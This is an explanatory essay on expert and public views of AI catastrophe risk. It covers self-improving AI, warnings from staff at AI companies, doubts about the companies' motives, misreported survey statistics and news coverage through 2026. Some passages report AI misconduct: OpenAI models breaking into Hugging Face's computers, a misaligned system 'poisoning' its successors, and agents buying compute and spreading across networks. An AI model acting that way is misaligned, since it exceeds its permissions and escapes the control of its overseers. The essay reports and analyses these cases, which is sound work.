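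Other things could well hinder an intelligence explosion. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and if those experiments must grow in step with the largest models, a shortage of computing power could prevent it. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, and nobody has good data on which research tasks will resist automation. Chan and colleagues describe an intelligence explosion as possible and consistent with the evidence, but they don't estimate how likely it is.

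They expect three kinds of harm, with different causes:

- Dangers such as cyberattacks, engineered viruses and job losses could arrive faster than society can prepare for them. AI could speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, for example, but a virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine.
- People could lose control of misaligned systems, especially if they no longer take part in the research and so lose the expertise to notice problems. A misaligned system might also "poison" its successors. At the extreme, the authors write, this could lead to human extinction.
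- A government or company with a sudden lead could escape the checks on its power. This could be misuse by whoever holds the lead, but the authors also describe a structural danger, in which rivals attack early because they fear falling behind.

Self-improving AI could therefore worsen several of the four causes of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risk), as most of the researchers interviewed by Field, Douglas and Krueger also said. Because it isn't a fifth cause, we still need to ask what a company leader who ranks it first expects to go wrong. Pachocki's main answer is misalignment, Amodei's is misalignment made worse by speed, and Chan and colleagues add concentrated power and a society that can't keep up. None of them gives much attention to everyday false information or bias.

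### Personal estimates

Statements with many signers rarely contain probabilities, because the signers would not agree on one. Individual employees are sometimes more explicit. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he did not want to contribute to a race between Anthropic and OpenAI to build systems that people might not be able to control. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He blames the companies' conduct rather than treating the race as a structural problem for which nobody is responsible.

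Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in support. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put his estimate of the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. He and Coxon agree less about their employer than about the danger, because Hubinger believes the company is trying its best.

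Hubinger uses "we" only for the claim that AI could kill everyone. The probability is his own estimate, and it is high compared with the surveys. The median respondent to the AI Impacts survey put extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%, with no deadline. LEAP's median expert gave a 5% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050, even if progress is rapid. Hubinger gives at least twice that probability to a worse outcome in less time. He may know more than the survey respondents about the latest models, since he works with those models and gave his estimate later. People who consider this outcome likely are also more inclined to work on preventing it, as he does.

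Other staff express concern without estimating the chance of disaster. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, wrote that he signed the July statement because companies have incentives to go as fast as they can "even if there are risks". He thought a change of pace might become necessary and would take preparation. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but he wrote in a later essay, quoted by Axios, that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible". He had in mind agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. We can't turn these remarks into a P(doom), and someone who wants the option of slowing down might think disaster fairly unlikely.

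In his criticism of the July statement, Soares described experts as divided between those who see a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilisation and those who see a chance of 90% or more. This covers only people who already consider the danger serious and leaves out the many researchers who put the chance below 2%. In the AI Impacts survey, 42% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, and some gave it no chance at all.

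### Staff and researchers with other priorities

Company staff have also organised against government misuse of AI, a danger that the September essays treat only briefly. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed the letter "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen restrictions on the use of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The letter attracted almost as many signatures as the July statement, and from fewer companies. Signing either one doesn't show which danger a person considers worse, but anyone who cites only the July statement will miss a concern that many staff share.

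Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, disagree with the companies' priorities more fundamentally. The UCL team's phrase for its respondents' outlook comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades. New methods may appear quickly, but hospitals, banks and governments adopt them slowly, particularly where errors are dangerous.

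"AI as Normal Technology" ranks the risks in nearly the opposite order to the one suggested by Pachocki's essay. It describes catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative of the risks it discusses. It treats misuse as a serious risk but argues that most of the defence belongs outside the model. For instance, a model that writes a marketing email can't tell whether someone will use it for fraud, whereas an email provider can filter suspicious messages. The paper argues that if AI is a normal technology, the most important risks are systemic ones such as inequality, job losses, concentrated power and the erosion of democracy. Most of these are structural risks, which Shah and colleagues set aside as hard for a developer to address.

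The main disagreement is about speed. If AI spreads over decades, people can find and correct its failures as they did with earlier technologies, but they may not have time if it compresses years of progress into months. The two sides are partly discussing different things, since Narayanan and Kapoor see adoption across the economy as the main bottleneck, while Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop inside AI companies. Both could be right if models improve very quickly while most organisations adopt them slowly. Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

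Slow adoption protects people less from an AI system that acts without permission. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's computers, which did not require Hugging Face to adopt them. The break-in makes misalignment harder to call speculative than it was in 2025, although it did little damage and doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely.

Narayanan and Kapoor also agree on some points with some of the people who fear such a catastrophe. In late 2025 they wrote a joint article with members of the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario describes AI rapidly becoming superhuman. Both groups agreed that alignment is an unsolved problem and that a very strong form of AGI, if it arrived soon, would not be a normal technology. Their disagreement is largely about whether such systems are coming soon, and so about which risks deserve attention now.

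### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Some critics argue that companies warn about extreme risks because it is good for business. Calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and a company that asks for regulation may hope for rules that burden its rivals more than itself, which economists call regulatory capture. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of both.

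In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a summary for his newsletter, Karpf writes that Amodei is worried but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". On this view, the public can't rely on the industry to restrain itself even if its warnings are sincere.

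Critics also point to timing. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that Amodei published an essay in June 2026 in the same week that Anthropic released a major new model, and shortly after the company filed draft papers for its share sale. This is weak evidence, because a company that releases models every few months will often publish a warning close to a release. A better test would check whether many warnings coincide with releases and fundraising more often than chance would predict.

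Amodei replies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He adds that he worked on AI's risks as early as 2016, long before the company existed. This counts against the idea that he invented the danger to sell a product. His claim about Anthropic's sacrifices is harder to assess without figures for what the company lost and what it would otherwise have done.

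Even a real sacrifice can have commercial benefits. Amodei says that many people join Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He presents this as a way of pulling the whole industry towards safety, and it may be one. But a reputation for caution also helps Anthropic recruit scarce talent, so a purely self-interested company might make some sacrifices for it too.

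We can learn more from cases in which honest concern and self-interest would lead a company to act differently, such as when it proposes rules. A company that mainly wanted an advantage would favour rules that preserve its lead, while one that mainly feared disaster would accept losing it. The evidence is mixed. In September Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is roughly what a self-interested company in the lead would want. But he also committed Anthropic to admitting independent evaluators whether or not its rivals did the same. Karpf objects that such monitors have little force, unlike the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent, who can rely on serious government penalties.

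Anthropic did not join the other companies that signed a July 2026 letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Simon Willison, it published its own position instead, in which Amodei warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale "distillation", the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Amodei also said the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Fewer free or copied models would make the world safer if he is right about misuse, but they would also protect Anthropic's sales, so his position doesn't show whether the motive is safety or commercial interest.

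Lobbying is more revealing, because companies do it with less publicity. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. According to Axios, he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits. If that is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with Pachocki's call for mandatory safety standards enforced by outside auditors. But Pachocki is one scientist at a large company, and he may have lost an internal argument. Anthropic has publicly asked for independent evaluation and regular risk reports that go beyond what California and New York law requires. We would need to know what its lobbyists ask for when a specific bill is under discussion to judge whether it means this.

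A company's conduct when caution is expensive also helps show whether its stated fears are sincere. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and the Pentagon, a powerful customer, penalized it. That refusal is hard to explain as marketing alone. OpenAI paused parts of its development after the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios. It also shut down the more capable of the two models involved, but lost little revenue because it had never planned to release that model. The clearest evidence of sincerity would be a company holding back a finished, profitable model while its competitors released theirs.

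People with no AI products to sell say the same. Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic. Hinton and Bengio work at universities and nonprofits, as do most of their co-authors on the September paper. The paper is not fully independent, since four of its 22 authors list a company affiliation and Mowshowitz names a fifth, Dawn Song, as a vice-president at Meta. But company profits don't explain well why so many outsiders put their names to it.

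The surveys of academic researchers partly support what the companies say. Many researchers see a real chance of disaster, so the companies did not make up the fear, but far fewer name it as their greatest worry. If self-interest distorts the companies' account, it probably does so mainly through what they leave out, such as job losses, bias and their own power.

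## How survey results change on the way to the headline

Survey respondents, unlike company leaders, depend on other people to sum up their views. Journalists, campaigners and sometimes the research teams keep making the same few errors in these summaries. Some make the surveyed researchers sound more frightened than they are, and others make them sound calmer. The correct figure often appears a few paragraphs below the wrong one, so the errors mostly mislead people who read only the headline.

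### What a median of 5% means

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent put the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5%. The 2022 survey had the same median, and Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, warned readers not to mistake this probability for the share of researchers who expect a disaster.

In her 2022 data, 9% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least even odds, up from 3% in 2016. The headline "5% of researchers expect extinction" would therefore not be wildly wrong about how many think disaster is more likely than not, but it would leave out the 48% who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. An accurate headline is hardly longer: "Half of AI researchers surveyed put risk of AI catastrophe at 5% or more".

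A more common mistake is to report the median as a fact about the world. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opens with the claim that "there's a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The respondents did not agree on 5% or any other number. Gizmodo also combined two questions. The 5% was the median for extinction or disempowerment from AI by any route, while respondents asked specifically about a failure to control AI gave a median of 10%. The headline "Typical AI researcher sees a 5% risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment" would have avoided both errors.

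Gizmodo went on to quote the researchers' warning that experts' predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth. OODA Loop, a technology news site, reported that Grace thought the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" was much more telling than the exact percentage. It also quoted Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University, who said that such surveys "don't have a good track record", and mentioned a 2012 study in which experts' long-run predictions about AI were no more accurate than the public's. Yet the headline it linked to was "There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct, say scientists".

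### When "at least 5%" becomes "5%"

The survey team also reported that 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. DailyAI dropped "at least", writing that almost 58% "believe there's a 5% chance" of extinction or something similarly dire. The New York Post's *Could AI cause human extinction?* uses nearly the same wording.

Omitting "at least" makes the worried majority sound less worried than it was. Since 38% of respondents gave 10% or more, only about 20% gave an answer from 5% up to 10%. Roughly two-thirds of the people reported as believing in a 5% chance had therefore given at least twice that. The correct wording would be "58% believe there's at least a 5% chance". DailyAI reported several of the survey's other thresholds correctly later in the same article.

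The Independent's *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say* reported that 48% of participants saw a 5% chance of extinction or other extremely bad outcomes. That figure covers only the optimists, who thought good outcomes from very capable AI more likely than bad ones. Among all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance. The article therefore understated the concern twice, by dropping "at least" and by applying the optimists' figure to the whole group. The accurate finding, that nearly half of the optimists saw at least a 5% chance of such outcomes, is arguably more newsworthy.

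### Means and medians

The mean answer to the direct question about AI and extinction was 16.2%, but 53% of those who answered it gave less than 10%. It would therefore be wrong to write that the typical researcher sees a 16% chance.

IFLScience made the opposite mistake, writing that "the mean prediction put the odds at 5 percent", when 5% was the median. IT Brew called 5% the "average estimate", which is ambiguous rather than false, since a median is one kind of average, but most readers will assume it refers to the mean.

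Reporting the median as the mean can suggest a trend that doesn't exist. A reader who knew that the mean answer to the same question was 15.7% in 2022, and then saw a "mean" of 5% for 2023, would think researchers' fears had fallen by two-thirds in a year. The 5% was the median, and the mean had risen slightly to 16%. Reports can avoid this confusion by giving both figures with their correct labels, which takes no more space.

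The percentages in the MIT Delphi study are means of experts' estimates. It is therefore safer to report its figure for dangerous capabilities as "experts' estimates averaged 21.5%" than as "experts see a 21.5% chance of catastrophe".

Axios made a different mistake with the same study. After listing the five most severe risks, it said that mitigations could make the harms less severe but that "the chances of them happening remained above 10%". Five risks did stay above 10%, but only three were on Axios's list. The percentages were also estimates of the chance that a harm becomes catastrophic by 2030, not that it happens at all. Axios could have written that "even with mitigations, three of these five kept a chance of catastrophe above 10%".

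### How a top worry became the only worry

Existential risk made up 3.4% of the UCL respondents' answers about their single greatest worry. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* wrongly implies that respondents who named a different greatest worry aren't worried about existential risk at all.

Other answers from the same survey show why a respondent's top worry shouldn't be treated as their only worry. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 77% of the UCL respondents chose misinformation and fake news from a list of ways AI could do harm. When they could write down only one worry, misinformation accounted for 8.8% of the answers. Interpreting those answers as the Intelligibberish headline does would mean that only 9% of AI researchers worry about misinformation, which is false. An accurate headline would be about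 as short as the original: "Only 3% of AI researchers surveyed name existential risk as their top worry".

Intelligibberish also described the 3% as a share of "the people actually building the systems", although most respondents were academics. The article is better than its headline, because it opens by referring to researchers' "top concern" and later notes that someone can take catastrophic risk seriously while ranking it below misinformation.

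The UCL team is partly responsible for the misreading. O'Donovan and colleagues write in their abstract that "only 3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risks". "Prioritise" could mean putting a risk first, which is what the question measured, or giving it some priority, which it did not. The abstract quotes the question in the same sentence, so a careful reader can work out which meaning is right. The main text is clearer because it refers to researchers who were "most worried" about existential risk.

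The team's article for Responsible AI UK encourages the error much more strongly. In the headline, the team asks whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat of AI and answers "Our survey suggests not". In a subheading, they ask what worries AI researchers and answer "Not human extinction". A question about respondents' single greatest worry can't support either answer. The team also misquotes the question as "What worries you most about AI?", omitting the words "one thing", which makes it less obvious that respondents could name only one worry.

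In the same article, its author, Ananya Karanam, corrects this by writing that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" and that a larger group worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI. She also suggests that the language of existential risk has spread from a Silicon Valley niche into the mainstream. Intelligibberish therefore mostly repeated, in blunter words, a claim from the survey team's own headline.

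### How 81 people became half of all AI researchers

In 2023 a claim spread that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. It comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences and received 738 responses, some of them partial. The survey, like the 2023 round, put different questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment to different random groups. The 10% figure is the median of 162 answers to a question that gave the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". When the cause was given as "future AI advances", the median of 149 answers was 5%.

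The "half" apparently comes from this second group. *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, a Techdirt article by the technology critic Nirit Weiss-Blatt, credits the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell with pointing out that only 81 people had answered 10% or higher.

The claim reached a large audience through *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (2023), a New York Times essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two founders of the Center for Humane Technology, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. They wrote that over 700 "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" took part, and that half of them saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment "from future A.I. systems". But AI Impacts had selected people for publishing at a conference, not for working at a leading company. The essay's description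 of the cause also fits the first question better than the second, and at least half of the people who answered the first question gave 5% or less.

Other versions left out more detail. Upcarta's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* quotes the Center for Humane Technology's website and a TIME article by the physicist Max Tegmark. Techdirt quotes Harris on Twitter, and BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct* reports on a talk by Harris and Raskin.

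| Version | What it claims | What it loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harari and colleagues | Half of over 700 people saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | That 162 people answered, and that the question was about failure to control AI |
| Center for Humane Technology | Half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction from failure to control AI | Disempowerment, and the difference between respondents and all researchers |
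| Tegmark | Half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI causes extinction | All of the above except the threshold |
| Harris on Twitter | "50% thought there was a 10% chance EVERYONE DIES" | The cause, disempowerment and "at least" |
| BroBible headline | Half of AI researchers believe AI could cause extinction | The probability as well |

The BroBible headline can both overstate and understate respondents' concern. It suggests that half of them firmly believe AI may well kill everyone, but it also implies that the other half think extinction is impossible. In the 2022 survey, only a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero.

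Harari and colleagues introduced the statistic by asking readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane after half of its engineers had put the chance of a fatal crash at 10%. Aircraft engineers can inspect the plane and know how often similar planes have crashed, whereas the survey respondents were guessing about machines that did not exist yet, over no set period, and many had never studied the question. Although the survey asked about future AI, the comparison also suggests that the danger lies in systems already on sale, since Harari and colleagues wrote that companies building "today's large language models" were racing to put humanity on that plane.

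Critics of the claim also made mistakes. Upcarta gives the survey a "response rate of 4 percent" by dividing the 162 people who answered the question by the 4,271 people contacted. But the organisers never showed the question to most of the survey's 738 respondents, and the real response rate was 17%. Grace explains that each question goes to a random sample of respondents, and that in the 2023 round an average of 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. With 162 randomly chosen people, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which makes the finding imprecise but far from meaningless.

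Weiss-Blatt called the claim false and said it was no coincidence that the survey had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Grace replied that the nearly identical 2016 survey did appear in one, as did the 2023 round. Weiss-Blatt's objection to the phrase "half of all AI researchers" is stronger, because 83% of the people contacted did not respond and the survey covered only two conferences.

"Half" was roughly right for the people who responded. In 2022, 48% of the 559 people who answered the general question about an extremely bad outcome put its probability at 10% or more. When AI Impacts repeated the question about failure to control AI in 2023, 51% of 661 people gave at least 10%. The 2023 claim misidentified the population and blurred the question, but its central number was about the same in a sample four times as large. Harari and colleagues could have written, "Of 162 AI researchers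 asked, half saw at least a 10% chance that humans lose control of AI and suffer extinction or permanent disempowerment."

Much smaller groups can also stand in for the field. In 2025, The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* asked five experts that question and reported that "three out of five said no". The Conversation was open about the number, and the experts' reasons may be worth reading, but five answers are far too few to estimate what share of experts would say no. Even if the editors had picked the five at random, the result would be compatible with anything from about 15% to 95%. Grace told TIME that people were probably more wrong about researchers' views when they had no surveys and could listen only to "the loudest five AI researchers on Twitter".

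### How "plausible" became "feared"

Another much-quoted figure is that 36% of researchers fear a nuclear-level catastrophe from AI. It comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, and its results are based on 327 people who had each co-authored at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of the researchers who met that standard. The sample leaned towards Americans (58% of respondents) and Twitter users (37% had found the survey there).

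The survey asked people whether they agreed that it is "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Fewer than 120 people, or 36%, chose "agree" or "weakly agree", and the instructions told people to choose "weakly agree" even if they leaned only slightly that way. The percentage leaves out those who called the question ill-posed or said they knew too little to answer.

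In April 2023, the Fortune story *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'* (Bove, 2023) reported that 36% of experts were "warning" of such an outcome. Improve the News' *Survey* went further with the headline "36% of Researchers Fear 'Nuclear Level' AI Catastrophe". But calling a catastrophe plausible is different from warning of it or fearing it. A researcher who puts the chance at 1% might well agree that a catastrophe is plausible and still rarely think about it.

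The number could also be too low as a measure of fear. Some respondents told Michael and colleagues that "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong, and that they would have agreed with a milder statement. The team concluded that 36% underestimates how many people are seriously concerned about AI's negative effects. Other respondents objected to the idea that AI makes decisions, since people choose the training data and decide where to use the system. The survey therefore doesn't measure how many language researchers fear AI. The strongest headline it safely supports is "36% of language researchers surveyed call a nuclear-scale AI catastrophe plausible."

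Here too, the researchers supplied part of the misleading wording. The phrase "nuclear-level catastrophe" comes from the label "AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe," which Michael and colleagues put above the statement in their paper. Respondents never saw this label, which leaves out the word "plausible" that appears in the statement.

Bove made two other errors. He attributed the survey to Stanford University, whose annual AI report had only reprinted the results of a team from New York University and elsewhere. This made a survey of one branch of AI look like Stanford's findings about experts in general. He also wrote that the experts' "most pressing concerns" included too much focus on making AI models bigger. Respondents said only whether they agreed with statements about research priorities, so the survey can't show which concern was most pressing.

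IFLScience reported the same result better. It kept the word "plausible" and the comparison with all-out nuclear war. Its main fault was describing language researchers as AI researchers in general.

### Old answers in the present tense

Michael and colleagues collected their survey answers months before ChatGPT launched, but Bove presented them in a story about the fears that followed the launch. Delays like this are common because surveys take time to analyse and writers cite them for years. In January 2026, the JLW Newsletter (2026) headed a section "What 2,778 Researchers Actually Think". The researchers had answered in October 2023, so "What 2,778 Researchers Thought in 2023" would have been accurate.

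Giving a figure's year doesn't help much if newer results are available. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, correctly dates its figure to 2022, when 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. By the 2023 round, that share had fallen to 38%. The page uses the older, more alarming number to show that such concerns "are widespread in this field", but the 2023 number would also show this. A fair version would be: "In 2023, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, down from 48 percent in 2022."

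Reassuring claims can be just as out of date. In the Responsible AI UK article, Karanam contrasts the UCL answers with a book "published last month" that predicts human extinction, but she doesn't mention that the answers were more than a year old. Intelligibberish used the same answers in 2026 to describe what researchers "actually fear".

Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* dates the one-sentence extinction statement to 2024, a year after the signers published it. The article also states that AI researchers in surveys "see human extinction as a plausible outcome". This fairly summarizes the views of the many respondents who gave extinction a real probability, but it leaves out those who gave it none.

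When Tech Brew covered the UCL survey in 2025, it needed only one sentence to warn readers that the fieldwork dated from the previous summer, before "the advent of reasoning models", which work through a problem step by step before they answer. It also correctly reported the shares of researchers who thought AI's benefits were greater than its risks (54%), about equal to them (33%) or smaller (9%).

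*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is a good example of how to compare two surveys. Its authors asked the audience of an event at Harvard University a version of the AI Impacts extinction question. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, and the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. The paper gives the 2023 survey's median, mean and number of answers, and lists reasons why the two groups might differ, rather than presenting the higher estimates as a surge in fear of AI. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, the authors had added a condition to the question, and people picked from ranges instead of writing a number. More than two years of AI progress had also passed between the surveys.

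## Which warnings the news carries and what readers take from them

Newsrooms choose which dangers to cover, so readers could get a distorted picture of expert concern even if every journalist quoted surveys correctly. Counts made since 2023 show that extinction is a small part of AI news, though a common complaint is that newsrooms cover it too often. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates AI risks, reports that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and discuss today's risks instead.

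### What articles about AI's harms cover

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles that national news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI, summarise each effect and categorise it. One article can report several effects, so the categories' shares of articles add up to more than 100%.

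| Category | Typical harms | Share of articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Societal | Job losses, unstable markets, election lies | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright infringement | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Overreliance, damage to mental health, loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse imagery, harassment, instructions for weapons | 8.3% |
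| Existential | Extinction, loss of control, misalignment | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Carbon emissions, mining for chip materials | 1.9% |

Among the articles that reported a harm, 25.3% mentioned economic harm and 7.2% mentioned existential risk. The full set of 42,853 articles about AI also includes those that reported no harm, and fewer than 3% of that set raised an existential risk.

GPT-4o made many mistakes, but not enough to change this conclusion. Allaham and colleagues compared its labels with their own on 1,060 harms and kept only categories in which it found at least 70% of the harms they had found. If it missed 30% of the existential harms and never applied that label wrongly, their true share would be about 10%. But it also applied labels wrongly, which would lower the figure.

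The count also gives a passing mention of extinction in the last paragraph the same weight as a front-page story. The team could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles on its list, largely because of paywalls and missing pages. And an average over almost three years can hide short periods when extinction may have led the news, such as the weeks after the extinction statement of May 2023. Even with these limits, we can reject the claim that most coverage of AI's harms was about extinction, at least up to late 2024, though extinction could still have had a disproportionate share of the big headlines.

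The 7.2% lies between the UCL team's two figures for researchers' greatest worries, 3.4% for existential risk alone and at most 12% for all fears of very powerful AI. The comparison is rough because each researcher named one worry, while an article can report many. The mismatches are larger for economic and environmental harm. A quarter of the articles covered economic harm, while 7.1% of the UCL answers were about jobs. Only 1.9% of the articles mentioned environmental harm, though the MIT panel's few specialists in the subject gave it a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The share of articles mentioning it has probably grown since 2024, because data centres became a prominent issue in the American election campaigns of 2026.

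We don't know how much the news covers the concentration of power, one of the five risks the MIT panel rated most severe. Allaham and colleagues had a category for it but left it out of their results because GPT-4o was bad at recognising it.

#### The same label for different fears

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) also sorted 12,385 articles from six countries by the seven broad categories of Slattery and colleagues' AI risk repository. GPT-4o matched human coders much better on this task. In the American articles, socioeconomic and environmental harm was the most common category (37.3%), followed by malicious use (31.1%), discrimination and toxic content (20.2%), safety and technical failures (20.0%) and misinformation (19.5%).

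Malicious use ranked high in the news, as it did among experts, but the articles often covered different kinds of misuse. It appeared in 43.1% of the articles from right-leaning American outlets, whose examples included the government using AI to "push a leftist agenda". Left-leaning outlets warned that AI could spread far-right conspiracy theories, and very few of their articles mentioned terrorists getting advice on biological weapons. The MIT specialists put weapons and cyberattacks near the top of their list, so readers of these outlets would have learned that misuse is a serious problem but not which kinds the specialists feared.

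The 20% for safety and technical failures is just as easy to misread. In this category, right-leaning outlets wrote about AI that might wipe out humanity, while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots whose safeguards break easily. Someone could cite the whole 20% as evidence that journalists are obsessed with rogue AI, although much of it concerns products that don't work well.

Neither study recorded whom the articles quoted. A count of sources would show whether warnings of extinction come mainly from company leaders, and how often journalists speak to the kind of researcher who answers surveys. Without such a count, we have to look at particular episodes.

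### How the warnings of September 2026 became news

A resignation gives a reporter a date, a person and a conflict with an employer. The UCL survey, with its 51 categories of worry, was harder to turn into a simple story. When it did make headlines, some writers picked the 3% figure for existential risk and made the story about extinction, although the survey found other worries more common.

Extinction also makes a better story than most harms. In the interview study *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a humanities scholar praised the "wonderful stories" in well-known books on superintelligence. The scholar added that a danger isn't the greatest one just because it is "simple and easy" to talk about.

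AI risk was highly newsworthy in September 2026. Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his colleague Hubinger gave his estimate of the chance of extinction, and Amodei called for a slowdown. By 15 September the Singaporean broadcaster CNA had published an explainer, *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), in which one expert suggested that slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

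Opinion polls then produced a second round of headlines. On 16 September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk, "in the wake of warnings from industry figures". Common Dreams' headline the same day was *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Two days later, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity. But people can see a moderate risk, or believe that something could happen, without fearing it much. Journalists had stretched the word "plausible" in the same way when reporting the 2022 survey of language researchers.

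These polls provided no new information about expert opinion. Company staff warned about AI, pollsters asked the public about the warnings, and news outlets published the answers as further news about extinction. A reader who saw five such stories in a fortnight might reasonably have thought that the evidence was growing.

The original reports were accurate about the people they quoted. Leaders of rival companies did say they feared losing control of AI, and they know their newest systems better than outsiders do. But Hubinger's estimate was much higher than the typical researcher's, so readers who heard only his would think the field more pessimistic than it is. The call for a slowdown was closer to the mainstream, judging by the survey of researchers that Sandle reported in November.

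#### Whether the coverage changed minds

Public opinion moved less than the headlines suggest. In February, 63% of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In October, the figure was 64% in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (AP-NORC), reported in Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

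The two figures are hard to compare directly because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC results chose a speed. Among Pew respondents with an opinion, 75% said "too quickly". Because the answer options differed, opinion could have shifted in either direction without the figures showing it.

Better evidence comes from a question that one pollster repeated. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In September the figure was 53%. The warnings evidently did not change this view, but people can become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to harm their daily lives.

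Democrats and Republicans may have moved apart on whether AI is advancing too quickly. In a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought it was. By October, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so. President Trump, a Republican, has opposed a slowdown, which may have influenced his supporters. Part of the change could also come from comparing polls by two different pollsters.

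How often outlets cover existential risk is a poor guide to how much their likely readers fear it. Up to late 2024, right-leaning outlets had raised it in 9.1% of their articles on AI's harms, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning ones. Yet YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%.

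### Whether extinction stories crowd out other worries

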